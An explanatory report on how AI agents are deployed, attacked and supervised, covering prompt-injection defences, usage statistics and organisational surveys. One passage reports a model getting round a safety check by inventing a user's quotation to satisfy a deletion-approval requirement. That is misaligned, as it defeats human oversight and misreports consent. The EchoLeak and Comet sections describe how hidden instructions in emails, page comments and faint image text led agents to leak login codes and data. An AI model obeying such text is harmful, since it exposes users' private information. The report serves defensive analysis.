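With SOPGuard, the violation rate fell to 0.00 in the benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the number the agent completed did not change significantly. The model calls that track the labels also cost extra.

The violation rate of zero doesn't count transfers that the user approves, so protection still depends on whether the user notices that something is wrong when the browser stops to ask. SOPGuard also relies on the model to trace where information came from. Wang and colleagues tried attacks on this step, and those optimised by software raised the violation rate slightly. The check they describe covers text that the agent types into pages, so a company would need a similar check for data in the web addresses the agent requests.

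In an office, the larger drawback may be interruptions. Copying totals from Norfield's portal into the company's web-based accounting system is a transfer between origins, so an employee might have to approve 40 transfers for 40 invoices. Letting the company approve that pair of sites in advance would save time, but an injected instruction could then also move data between them without an employee's approval.

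### What the other defences cost

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions. This training has little downside for users and is probably the main reason that attack success rates without safeguards have fallen so much. But a more capable model isn't always more resistant. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Fable 5.1, at 0.28% of attempts. Training also doesn't guarantee resistance. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, which sells its own browser agent, has conceded that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

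Filters check pages for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Their main drawback is false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 contaminated pages and 100 clean ones for each type of destination, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages, but it flagged 27% of clean Reddit pages and 44% of clean Google Forms. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of the contaminated pages. If one page in 1,000 contains an attack, a filter that catches every attack but flags 27% of clean pages produces about 270 false alarms for each real attack. Blocking every flagged page would make the agent nearly useless for web research.

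Software can also check the agent's actions. Anthropic's auto mode combines a filter on incoming text with a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Microsoft uses similar layers of defense, according to PYMNTS. One of them, spotlighting, marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text.

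Approval gates take employees' time, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. A gate also has to be outside the model's control. In one case during internal use at Anthropic, with no attacker involved, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it by inventing a quotation from the user. An approval button that only the employee could press would have prevented this. Cases in which the model worked around a safety check made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored.

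Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when an attack works. An agent that can't read payroll can't leak it, and one that can only save drafts can't send them to a stranger. Restrictions also limit the agent's usefulness, but a company can sometimes avoid this by dividing the job between two agents. One could read Norfield's portal without access to anything else and return only an invoice number and a total. The surrounding software would check that both are in the right format. The second agent, which has access to the company's files, would never see the portal's text. A malicious portal could still supply a false total, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the second agent. This arrangement suits invoices better than open-ended research, where the useful result is a page of text.

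### EchoLeak and the Comet flaws

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material. Copilot's answer could then cause the employee's software to request an outside web address with some of that material included in the address itself. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

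All three parts of Willison's trifecta were present. Copilot had access to the employee's private files, anyone could add untrusted text by sending an email, and displaying the answer could send data out. Microsoft already filtered for injections and restricted outside links, but the researchers got around both. Copilot used only the employee's normal access rights, so more careful permission checks wouldn't have stopped the leak.

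In August 2025, Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet. Its researchers hid instructions in a comment on a public web page. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent went to the user's email account, found a login code and posted it where the attacker could read it. Perplexity issued a fix, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. In October, Brave showed that Comet could also pick up instructions from text in images that people could barely see. The security firm LayerX reported that a specially made link could get Comet to send out data from connected services such as email.

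These disclosures don't show how often such an attack would work against a typical user, because researchers publish the attempt that succeeded and rarely count the ones that failed. They also don't show how many criminals have tried the same thing unnoticed. In an experiment, researchers can calculate a success rate because they know how many attacks they made. They can also change one thing at a time. Wang and colleagues ran BrowserOS with and without SOPGuard, so they could attribute the drop in leaks to SOPGuard.

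The real cases are better evidence about complete products than the experiments are. A test of the model alone would have missed EchoLeak, because it depended on how Copilot's search, filters and display worked together. Brave's retest showed how a repair to a real product can fall short. Attackers can also start far from the agent, as they did at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

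On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance through unauthorised withdrawals that went on for nearly four hours. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance says the attackers had spent months getting into its systems (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026). They used fake job interviews and a tampered developer tool (Slashdot, 2026; Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). After compromising engineers' computers, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the systems that controlled its wallets (Radar Digital, *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*, 2026).

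Security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the attack was the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. This is a reasonable reading, since criminals were using fake recruiters and tampered software long before AI agents. But it doesn't settle how much the tool contributed, because attackers who had controlled engineers' computers for months might have reached the wallets without it, only more slowly.

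The theft also isn't clear evidence about prompt injection. Someone who controls an engineer's computer doesn't need to hide an instruction in a web page, because they can type it into the AI tool as if they were the engineer. Filtering incoming pages wouldn't stop this, and a model trained to prioritize its user's instructions would follow the thief's. Narrow permissions would help more, as would requiring a second person, on a different computer, to approve wallet access.

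## What usage records show

How much damage a mistake or a planted instruction can do depends on which jobs people give their agents and how closely they watch them. Providers have records of both, because the agents' requests pass through their servers. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) counts sessions with the company's office agent. Yang and colleagues counted requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Anthropic counted tool calls in its autonomy study of February 2026 and, for its coding agent Claude Code, also counted sessions.

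| Study | Main sample | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 1.2 million sessions from more than 600,000 organisations | 11–31 May 2026 |
| Comet | All agent requests from 100,000 randomly chosen users of the agent | 9 July–22 October 2025 |
| Anthropic's autonomy study | 998,481 tool calls by customers' software, plus Claude Code sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 |

In all three studies a model assigned the categories, so the researchers could work with large samples without reading customers' files.

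### Office work in Claude Cowork

Anthropic sorted the Cowork sessions into 20 categories. The largest, at 33.4% of sessions, was business process and operations, which includes combining scattered updates into one report, building onboarding checklists and reconciling spreadsheets. Content creation and copywriting, such as slide decks and proposals, came second with 16.4%. Software development made up 8.7%, the upkeep of software systems 7%, research 6.4%, data analysis 5.8%, document processing 4.1% and sales 4%. Legal and compliance work made up 1.3%, and customer support 0.8%.

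Anthropic describes the two largest categories as "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's core responsibility. The data can't establish this, because the categories are based on the task, not the job of the person who asked. Reconciling spreadsheets is a side task for a hiring manager but may be the main job of someone in accounts. There was also no separate category for finance, HR or marketing. Anthropic acknowledges that much of that work was counted under business process and operations, which probably partly explains why that category is so large.

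The percentages also don't measure how much people use Cowork. Anthropic collected sessions up to a fixed maximum per hour, and the total averages about 2,400 an hour. Suppose Cowork had 24,000 sessions in a busy hour and 4,800 in a quiet one. A cap of 2,400 would take a tenth of the first and half of the second, so jobs that run at quiet times would count for too much. The sample also contains only about two sessions per organisation, which is good evidence that many organisations have tried Cowork but doesn't show how many use it every week.

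Anthropic started the sample on 11 May because the shares had shifted around that date, apparently after a change in its labelling system. Anyone comparing two releases of such figures could easily mistake a change in labelling for a change in what people do.

About 5% of the sessions were personal, even though the sample covers only organisations. In the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on Claude usage, the personal share in spring 2026 was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Those figures combine Cowork with ordinary chat, so they are weak evidence about agents.

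### Personal and professional use of Comet

Yang and colleagues counted a request only if Comet's agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. They excluded enterprise customers, so their results describe people with individual accounts, some of whom use Comet for work.

They found that 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. By topic, 36% concerned productivity, 21% learning and research, 16% media and 10% shopping. The five most common tasks were:

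- helping with course exercises (9.4%)
- summarising or analysing research (6.7%)
- creating or editing documents and forms (6.6%)
- searching for products (6.4%)
- searching for research (6.0%)

Ten of the 90 tasks in the scheme made up 55% of all requests, and half of those ten were course or research work. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students on 3 September and promoted it on campuses, so its marketing may partly explain the share of educational requests.

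The professional share is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 requests with reference labels, and its choice of context (personal, professional or educational) matched the label 83% of the time. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but if most went one way, the true professional share could be several points above or below 30%. LinkedIn was the most common website for professional requests, and the classification scheme includes job applications as a task, so some of the use counted as professional was probably people looking for a job.

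Usage was concentrated in a few occupations, which a classifier inferred from people's requests. People in digital technology were 28% of those who tried the agent and made 30% of the requests. Together with people in academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, they accounted for over 70% of both. But digital technology also made up 26% of all Comet users, so its lead mostly reflects who had installed the browser. People in marketing and sales made 10.5% of agent requests, though they were only 7.2% of users. The share of requests was lower than the share of users in finance, including accounting, at 8.6% compared with 10.0%.

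Enthusiasts also had a large influence on the results. People who got access on the first day were 4.3% of users but made 18.9% of the agent requests. On average, they made about nine times as many requests per person as those who joined when Comet opened to everyone in October.

Google's online documents, email, LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon together accounted for 43% of requests. For account management, such as logging in and changing settings, the five most common sites accounted for only 28%. A developer can test a browser agent thoroughly on Gmail, but supplier portals like Norfield's are probably among the thousands of sites that nobody tests individually.

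Perplexity has since released data on Computer, a more autonomous agent that can work across applications and hand parts of a job to other agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) covers Computer's first three months, from 27 February to 27 May. In a sample of 100,000 requests, 25.8% were for research and analysis and 18.6% were for creating documents and similar output. The Comet study covered a different product and used different categories, so the two sets of percentages can't show a trend.

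### Tool calls in customers' own software

Anthropic's autonomy study covers agents that other companies have built on its models. Nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls came from software engineering, while customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few percent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites an analysis that found a similar concentration on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many providers, where programming accounted for 58% of tokens. Both analyses cover software that developers connect to a model, so they may miss office employees who use finished products.

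According to Anthropic, 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

Claude made these judgments from the text surrounding each call. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's judgments that no person was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats 73% as an upper bound. In the accounts department's email workflow, for example, a classifier might conclude that a person is guiding the agent because each supplier's message contains text that a person wrote.

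This figure is an upper bound only on the human involvement that Anthropic could see. If a company's workflow queues every draft for an employee to check, that check happens in the company's software, after Anthropic's record ends. The classifier can overcount human involvement during the task and miss reviews that happen later, and nobody outside the company can tell which error is larger.

Even if only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a high share of jobs could include one. If the invoice agent made its usual 83 calls and then emailed the list to Norfield, one call in 84, or 1.2%, would be irreversible, but every job would include that call. The 0.8% could also be too high, because Anthropic couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones. It doesn't know, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades in its sample ever took place.

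People seemed to be less involved in more complex tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, compared with 67% on the most complex. This may be partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may account for a disproportionate share of complex tasks, but it couldn't measure experience in this sample.

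### Records from OpenAI and Microsoft

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. All six researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users of ChatGPT or Codex used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on business and enterprise plans. Yet Codex produced 63.3% of all the output tokens that business and enterprise users received from the two products.

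The gap is large because a minority of people use Codex heavily and agents produce a lot of text as they work. Among legal staff, Codex produced 17.6% of all tokens, but the average legal user got only 1.9% of their tokens from it. A vendor could truthfully quote either number, but a reader who saw only the first would greatly overestimate how many legal staff work with an agent.

Growth rates can be misread in the same way. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that weekly enterprise Codex users in legal jobs grew 108-fold between February and the summer, while those in engineering grew fivefold. The announcement doesn't give starting numbers. For example, legal users could have grown from 10 to 1,080 and engineering users from 10,000 to 50,000, in which case engineering would have added far more people.

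OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers outside software development. Even so, Johnston and colleagues found that the most common tasks in every group they studied were related to software.

Microsoft's published figures are harder to compare. Microsoft (2026) analysed more than 100,000 chats in Microsoft 365 Copilot and found that 49% supported "cognitive work", such as analysis and problem solving. A chat in which Copilot explains a spreadsheet would count the same as one in which it changes the file. Microsoft researchers have also studied 13.5 million conversations between developers and coding agents, but according to *AgentLogs* (2026), they published only aggregate results. Without the logs, outsiders can't relabel the conversations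 to see whether different categories would change the results.

### Whether supervision changes form or thins out

The most detailed evidence on how people oversee agents comes from Claude Code. At the time of the autonomy study, the tool asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

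Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which gives this interpretation some support. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it.

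Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), fits the same interpretation. It used a classifier to attribute each important decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 to either the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. They may well have stopped checking individual commands because they were concentrating on the plan.

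But the same figures could also mean that people are watching less. If users interrupt 9% of turns, the other 91% run until Claude stops, and under full auto-approval nobody has to approve any action. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of them, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% share of interruptions for context and corrections also holds for experienced users, they step in for that reason in only about 3% of turns.

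The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The data on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so these users had to average about five sessions a day. People who distrusted the agent may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions, and auto-approval could have risen partly because they left.

Later data strengthen the case for thinning out, at least for approvals of single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve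 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic was also arguing for automated checks in place of manual approval, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of the prompts.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. This is the best evidence that supervision has partly moved elsewhere, since people who approved everything by reflex would have approved the plans too. A rejection may only mean that the user changed their mind, but it shows that they read the plan.

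Evidence from outside the providers suggests that people do most of their supervision of coding agents at a third point, after the agent has finished a turn. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, found that users interrupted agents in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against their output in 45.7%, often with corrections or reports of failures. Supervising afterwards works fairly well for code, which developers can test and restore to an earlier version, but it would be too late for an email already sent to Norfield.

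These records suggest that people focus less on individual actions and more on plans and results. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on the job. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test, and that in other fields checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it. In the example of the legal department's contracts, a lawyer who approves the plan and glances at the finished spreadsheet could easily miss 40 swapped renewal dates.

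Running several agents at once divides a person's attention further. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI employees who used Codex ran at least five agents at once at some point during one week in June 2026. This was much less common outside the company, where about two-thirds of organisational users never ran two at once. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use and work with the people who build the product, so their habits are a poor guide to how an accounts department uses agents today.

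Approval rates from before August 2026 are also becoming outdated. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, replacing approval prompts with automated checks. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A fall in manual approvals after those dates would reflect the new default at least as much as any change in users' trust. Experiments are needed to find out whether people catch dangerous actions when a prompt does appear, because logs record only the click.

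### Usage and value

Heavy use is weak evidence that an agent is worth its cost. OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user, which it treats as a proxy for depth of use. In June 2026, the top 10% generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. But an agent that fails and starts again produces more tokens than one that succeeds the first time, and longer output raises the count whether or not it is useful.

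Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task sent by a sample of individual Codex users. The share of users who sent at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These estimates have a similar weakness, because the model made them from the text of the requests, which doesn't show whether Codex delivered what people asked for.

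Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions looked for signs of success, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. By its strictest measure, 15% of sessions by apparent novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of those by users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. These figures may underestimate success, because a satisfied user can leave without confirming anything. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the work afterwards.

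Perplexity makes the boldest estimate of agents' value. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* matched 10,000 pairs of sessions that began with nearly identical requests, one in the company's search product and one in Computer, its agent. Computer worked alone for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for the search product. From these pairs, the study estimates that a person would need 269 minutes to finish a task with search alone and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87% less time.

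The 26 minutes were measured, but the 269 minutes include an estimate for the remaining manual work, which nobody timed. As PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out, three of the four authors work for Perplexity, and the study includes no competing product. People who type the same first request into two products may also want different things, such as a quick answer from one and a finished report from the other. If so, many of the search users would never have spent 269 minutes on the task.

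In the study, users' next messages also showed medium or high dissatisfaction less often after requests to Computer (1.3%) than after searches (2.9%). This measure misses problems that users don't notice or don't complain about. If the invoice agent wrongly reports that NF-2231 matches and the employee thanks it, the error isn't counted as dissatisfaction. The company would learn more by checking its own accounts to see how many of the discrepancies the agent reported led to a corrected invoice, and how many discrepancies it missed were found later.

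## What deploying organisations report

Usage records don't show how companies build their agents or whether the agents were worth their cost, so researchers have to ask the companies. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) did this between April and November 2025 with 20 sets of interviews and an online survey.

### Twenty interviews and 86 systems

Each interview covered one agent that already had real users. Fourteen agents were in full production and six were in the final phase of a pilot. Two to five researchers, none affiliated with the organisation, questioned its engineers for 30 to 90 minutes. Pan and colleagues started with contacts at large technology companies and then looked for other industries and smaller firms, but 15 of the 20 agents came from late-stage or mature organisations.

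The survey had 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The main results cover the 86 who said their system was in production or in a pilot, both of which the study counts as "deployed". Every question was optional, and many people skipped the later ones.

| Finding | Share | Answers | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | 56–80% |
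| People check whether the agent's output is correct | 74% | 31 | 59–90% |
| The agent retrieves confidential or sensitive data | 69% | About 29 | 52–86% |
| The team compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 39% | About 31 | 22–56% |

The margins of error assume a random sample, but Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley summit on agents, an online course, a practitioners' meetup and social media. They don't present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is much better evidence of how experienced teams build agents, and why, than of what the average company does.

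### Fixed sequences and short runs

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had largely fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, though the model had some freedom within each task. Under a strict definition, many of these agents would be workflows. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan. That agent moved code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, in a sandbox where automated tests checked every change.

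The survey supports this. In it, 68% of agents stopped for a person within 10 steps, and 47% stopped within five. The invoice agent's 83 tool calls would have been unusual, although respondents may have counted steps differently.

Prototypes and research systems in the survey ran for longer than deployed systems. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams reduce autonomy as they move towards deployment. That fits what the engineers told them, but the survey compares different systems rather than following the same ones over time. Some prototypes may have been newer designs that continued to run for as long after launch.

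The models are also old by now. Ten teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and companies may have relaxed their limits since. More recent interviews suggest that they haven't removed them. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, September 2026) reports on interviews for the OECD with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None of the organisations had deployed agents with unrestricted autonomy, though even an agent that works all day and asks only before making a payment would count as restricted. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person had to review or approve the work. Companies mostly chose structured tasks with results they could verify and errors they could contain or reverse.

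### Reliability by design

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 11 of 29 respondents (38%) ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, more than chose any other category. The teams had still put agents into production, mostly by limiting what a mistake could affect.

Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. Three others let their agents make changes but had them work in a sandbox first. One of those agents rewrites code in a mirrored copy of the system, and software verifies the changes before they go into the real one.

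One team built a narrow interface between the agent and the team's production systems. The agent can call only the functions in this interface, which hides how those systems work. The invoice agent's `search_portal` tool is a small version of this, since it can look up an invoice but can't dispute one.

Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but the agent could get round the restrictions when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

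Many teams also released their agents to staff first, since colleagues can spot an error before it reaches a customer. Of the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served employees, 40% served external customers and 8% served other software. But 15 of the 20 interview cases had external business users, so agents that start with staff can still be released outside the company later. In those settings the agent typically assisted an expert, who made the final decision.

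These measures have drawbacks. A person still has to make any changes when an agent is read-only, and an expert who signs off every result may become the bottleneck. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks, and most of the agents in the survey handled confidential data. Interviewees said they put output quality ahead of security, and they largely expected the restricted design to keep the agents secure. For privacy, some relied on contracts that forbid model providers to train on their data, but these contracts don't stop prompt injection.

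Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers for measuring accuracy. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. Changing models is risky without such test tasks. One team kept older models running beside newer ones because an upgrade could break instructions the team had tuned to the old model's behaviour.

### An insurance approval and a system failure

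Pan and colleagues' case C01 helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The agent always works through three tasks in the same order:

1. It looks up the patient's coverage.
2. It reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary.
3. It identifies risks.

The agent decides how to carry out each of the three tasks but can't skip any or add others. A second model then gives each response a confidence score. Experts check the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

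The random sample matters because the second model can be confident and wrong, but it is a slow way to find errors. Suppose the system produces 900 high-confidence responses a month, 2% of them are wrong, and experts check 45. The experts would have about a 40% chance of seeing none of the 18 errors that month. Over a year they would get a fair idea of the error rate, but most of the wrong responses would have gone out unchecked.

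The team can't wait for the insurer's reaction, because it comes late, as a financial loss or a delay in the patient's approval. No public test data existed, so experts spent months collecting and labelling examples.

The agent in case C16 helps engineers respond when a company's online services fail. It investigates through the kind of narrow interface described above, sending simple subtasks to smaller models and difficult reasoning to stronger ones. It writes a bug report and proposes a plan of action. An engineer reviews the plan and carries it out, because the agent can't change the live system.

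The agent therefore can't directly make the failure worse, but a convincing wrong diagnosis could send an engineer to the wrong part of the system while customers wait. The engineer can usually tell sooner than the clinician whether a fix has worked.

Interviewees in several such cases said their agents were more than ten times faster than people. They reasoned that even an agent that takes five minutes finishes sooner than a busy colleague for whom the task is a side job. This comparison includes the wait for someone to start, so it doesn't show a tenfold saving in labour. For example, if a nurse needs 20 minutes to prepare a request and 10 minutes to check the agent's version, the agent halves the nurse's work. If the nurse can't check it until the next morning, the request may not go out any sooner.

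### What conference speakers describe

Engineers also describe their agents at conferences. For *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) gathered 234 recorded talks from September 2024 to September 2025. They excluded 96 as unsuitable and studied the other 138, although they write in the introduction that they analyse all 234.

The advice in the talks is close to what Pan and colleagues heard. Teams start with simple tasks, test thoroughly and extend an agent's autonomy in stages. They begin with few agents and add another only when it measurably improves results. They use fixed workflows for predictable jobs. According to the talks, connecting tools, managing memory and building ways to monitor and debug the agent take more development time than working on the model's behaviour.

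The speakers reported problems as well as successes. Early deployments were unstable, and several ideas for agents failed because they didn't meet a business need. Some teams responded by choosing projects more carefully or by combining language models with older machine-learning methods.

The study doesn't report how many speakers made each point, so a point made by one team could carry as much weight as one made by fifty. A model extracted the findings from automatic transcripts, and three other models checked them before two of the researchers reviewed the results. Some errors still got through. The list of agent software includes "Line Graph" and "Land Graph" as well as LangGraph, and "Pedantic AI", which is probably Pydantic AI. These errors don't undermine the broad findings, but they suggest that the checks were less thorough than this process would imply.

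The two studies also probably share a bias. Companies choose which projects to present on stage and which engineers may talk to researchers, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that talks may favour successful or vendor-driven projects. The studies' agreement is good evidence of what successful teams consider sensible practice, but it can't show that the practice caused their success, because teams that failed may have done the same.

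### Official figures for AI use

Government statistics cover ordinary companies much better, but they count all AI use, not just agents. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2% of firms in member countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The share among large firms was 52.0%. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were all above 35%.

*AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) summarises a later OECD report in which text analysis and text generation were the most common technologies, and workflow automation was also widely used. A firm whose only AI is a chatbot for drafting marketing copy counts the same as one with agents in every department. Adoption grew more slowly in several sectors in 2025, including information and communication, where many firms already used AI. Firms that held back cited lack of expertise, cost, difficulty connecting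 AI to existing systems, and privacy and legal concerns.

Even official figures depend heavily on what the survey asks. The US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods and services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. A furniture maker that used AI only to match invoices could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

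Surveys of executives give even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

The OECD also surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 2026. It describes the results as representative across 13 countries, although in Belgium and Poland it surveyed only workers. These surveys too cover AI in general, so they are most useful for what they show about jobs.

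### "Experimenting", "deployed" and "at scale"

The most widely quoted figures on agents come from McKinsey, which found that 62% of organisations were "at least experimenting" with them in mid-2025. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* breaks this down into 23% that were scaling an agent somewhere in the organisation and 39% that had begun experimenting. The full report, McKinsey (2025), adds that no more than 10% were scaling agents in any given business function, such as IT or marketing.

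These figures can all be true at once. If one company scales an agent in IT and another scales one in customer service, both count towards the 23%, but each counts towards only one function's total.

MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG surveyed 2,102 executives, and two accounts of the survey describe the same result differently. iAfrica reported that 35% of companies were "exploring" agentic AI, while *The emerging agentic enterprise* (2025), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reported that 35% were "already using it".

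McKinsey repeated its survey between 4 May and 8 June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

| What the survey counts | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| At least experimenting with agents | 62% | McKinsey, 2025 |
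| "Exploring" or "using" agentic AI | 35% | MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, 2025 |
| Scaling agents somewhere in the organisation | 23% | McKinsey, 2025 |
| Scaling agents in IT, the leading function | 12% | McKinsey, 2026 |
| Scaling agents in manufacturing, the last function | 3% | McKinsey, 2026 |

ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* quotes McKinsey as saying that about two in ten respondents to the newer survey had reached the scaling phase for agents "across their organization", compared with 47% for chatbots. This probably isn't a decline from the 23% in 2025, because scaling across an organisation is a stricter condition than scaling somewhere in it. The 12% for IT is slightly above the previous year's maximum of 10% for any function, which suggests modest growth.

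McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) now separates piloting from experimenting. This helps because "experimenting" could previously cover anything from a brief trial to a year of weekly use by a small team. The report also finds that organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion are moving to scale much faster than smaller ones.

### Who answers, and why

Official surveys try to reach companies whether or not they care about AI. Most others rely on volunteers, who tend to be interested in the subject and probably use more digital tools than people who don't respond. A survey of small and medium-sized firms shows how much this can matter. Inc. Arabia's *A New OECD Report Finds AI Adoption Rising Among SMEs* puts AI use among these firms at 61%, which is higher than the official figure for large firms. The OECD also ran this survey, but its *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026)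 describes the sample of over 2,000 firms as "non-representative".

Respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey answered online, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, though most companies in any country are small. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy. This keeps countries with many respondents from dominating the results, but it doesn't correct for any overrepresentation of large companies or AI enthusiasts.

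The respondents are also individuals, so several could work for the same company. McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances* describes the 1,993 participants in 2025 as people "at all levels of the organization". An employee outside IT may not know about a pilot in another department, and an executive who paid for one has a reason to call it a success. McKinsey and BCG sell advice on adopting AI, so they benefit when companies believe that competitors are ahead, though this doesn't make their numbers wrong.

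Pan and colleagues' interviewees may have been franker because they were anonymous and could describe unsolved problems without embarrassing their employers. Several of the researchers work at IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and the project received gifts from companies that sell AI products or services, including Amazon, Google and SAP. Still, a vendor would not choose to advertise the study's findings of short runs and constant human checks.

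### Reported gains and comparison groups

The easiest figures to find on returns are self-reported. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity. The same share of Pan and colleagues' respondents named higher productivity as a reason for building their agent, which is a goal rather than a result.

FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that individuals' gains from AI were not translating into earnings growth at most organisations in McKinsey's survey, and that operating costs were limiting AI use at several companies. Pan and colleagues' interviewees considered running costs negligible, but they were comparing those costs with the salaries of doctors and senior engineers. An agent that replaces a few minutes of routine office work saves much less in salary, so its running costs are harder to recover.

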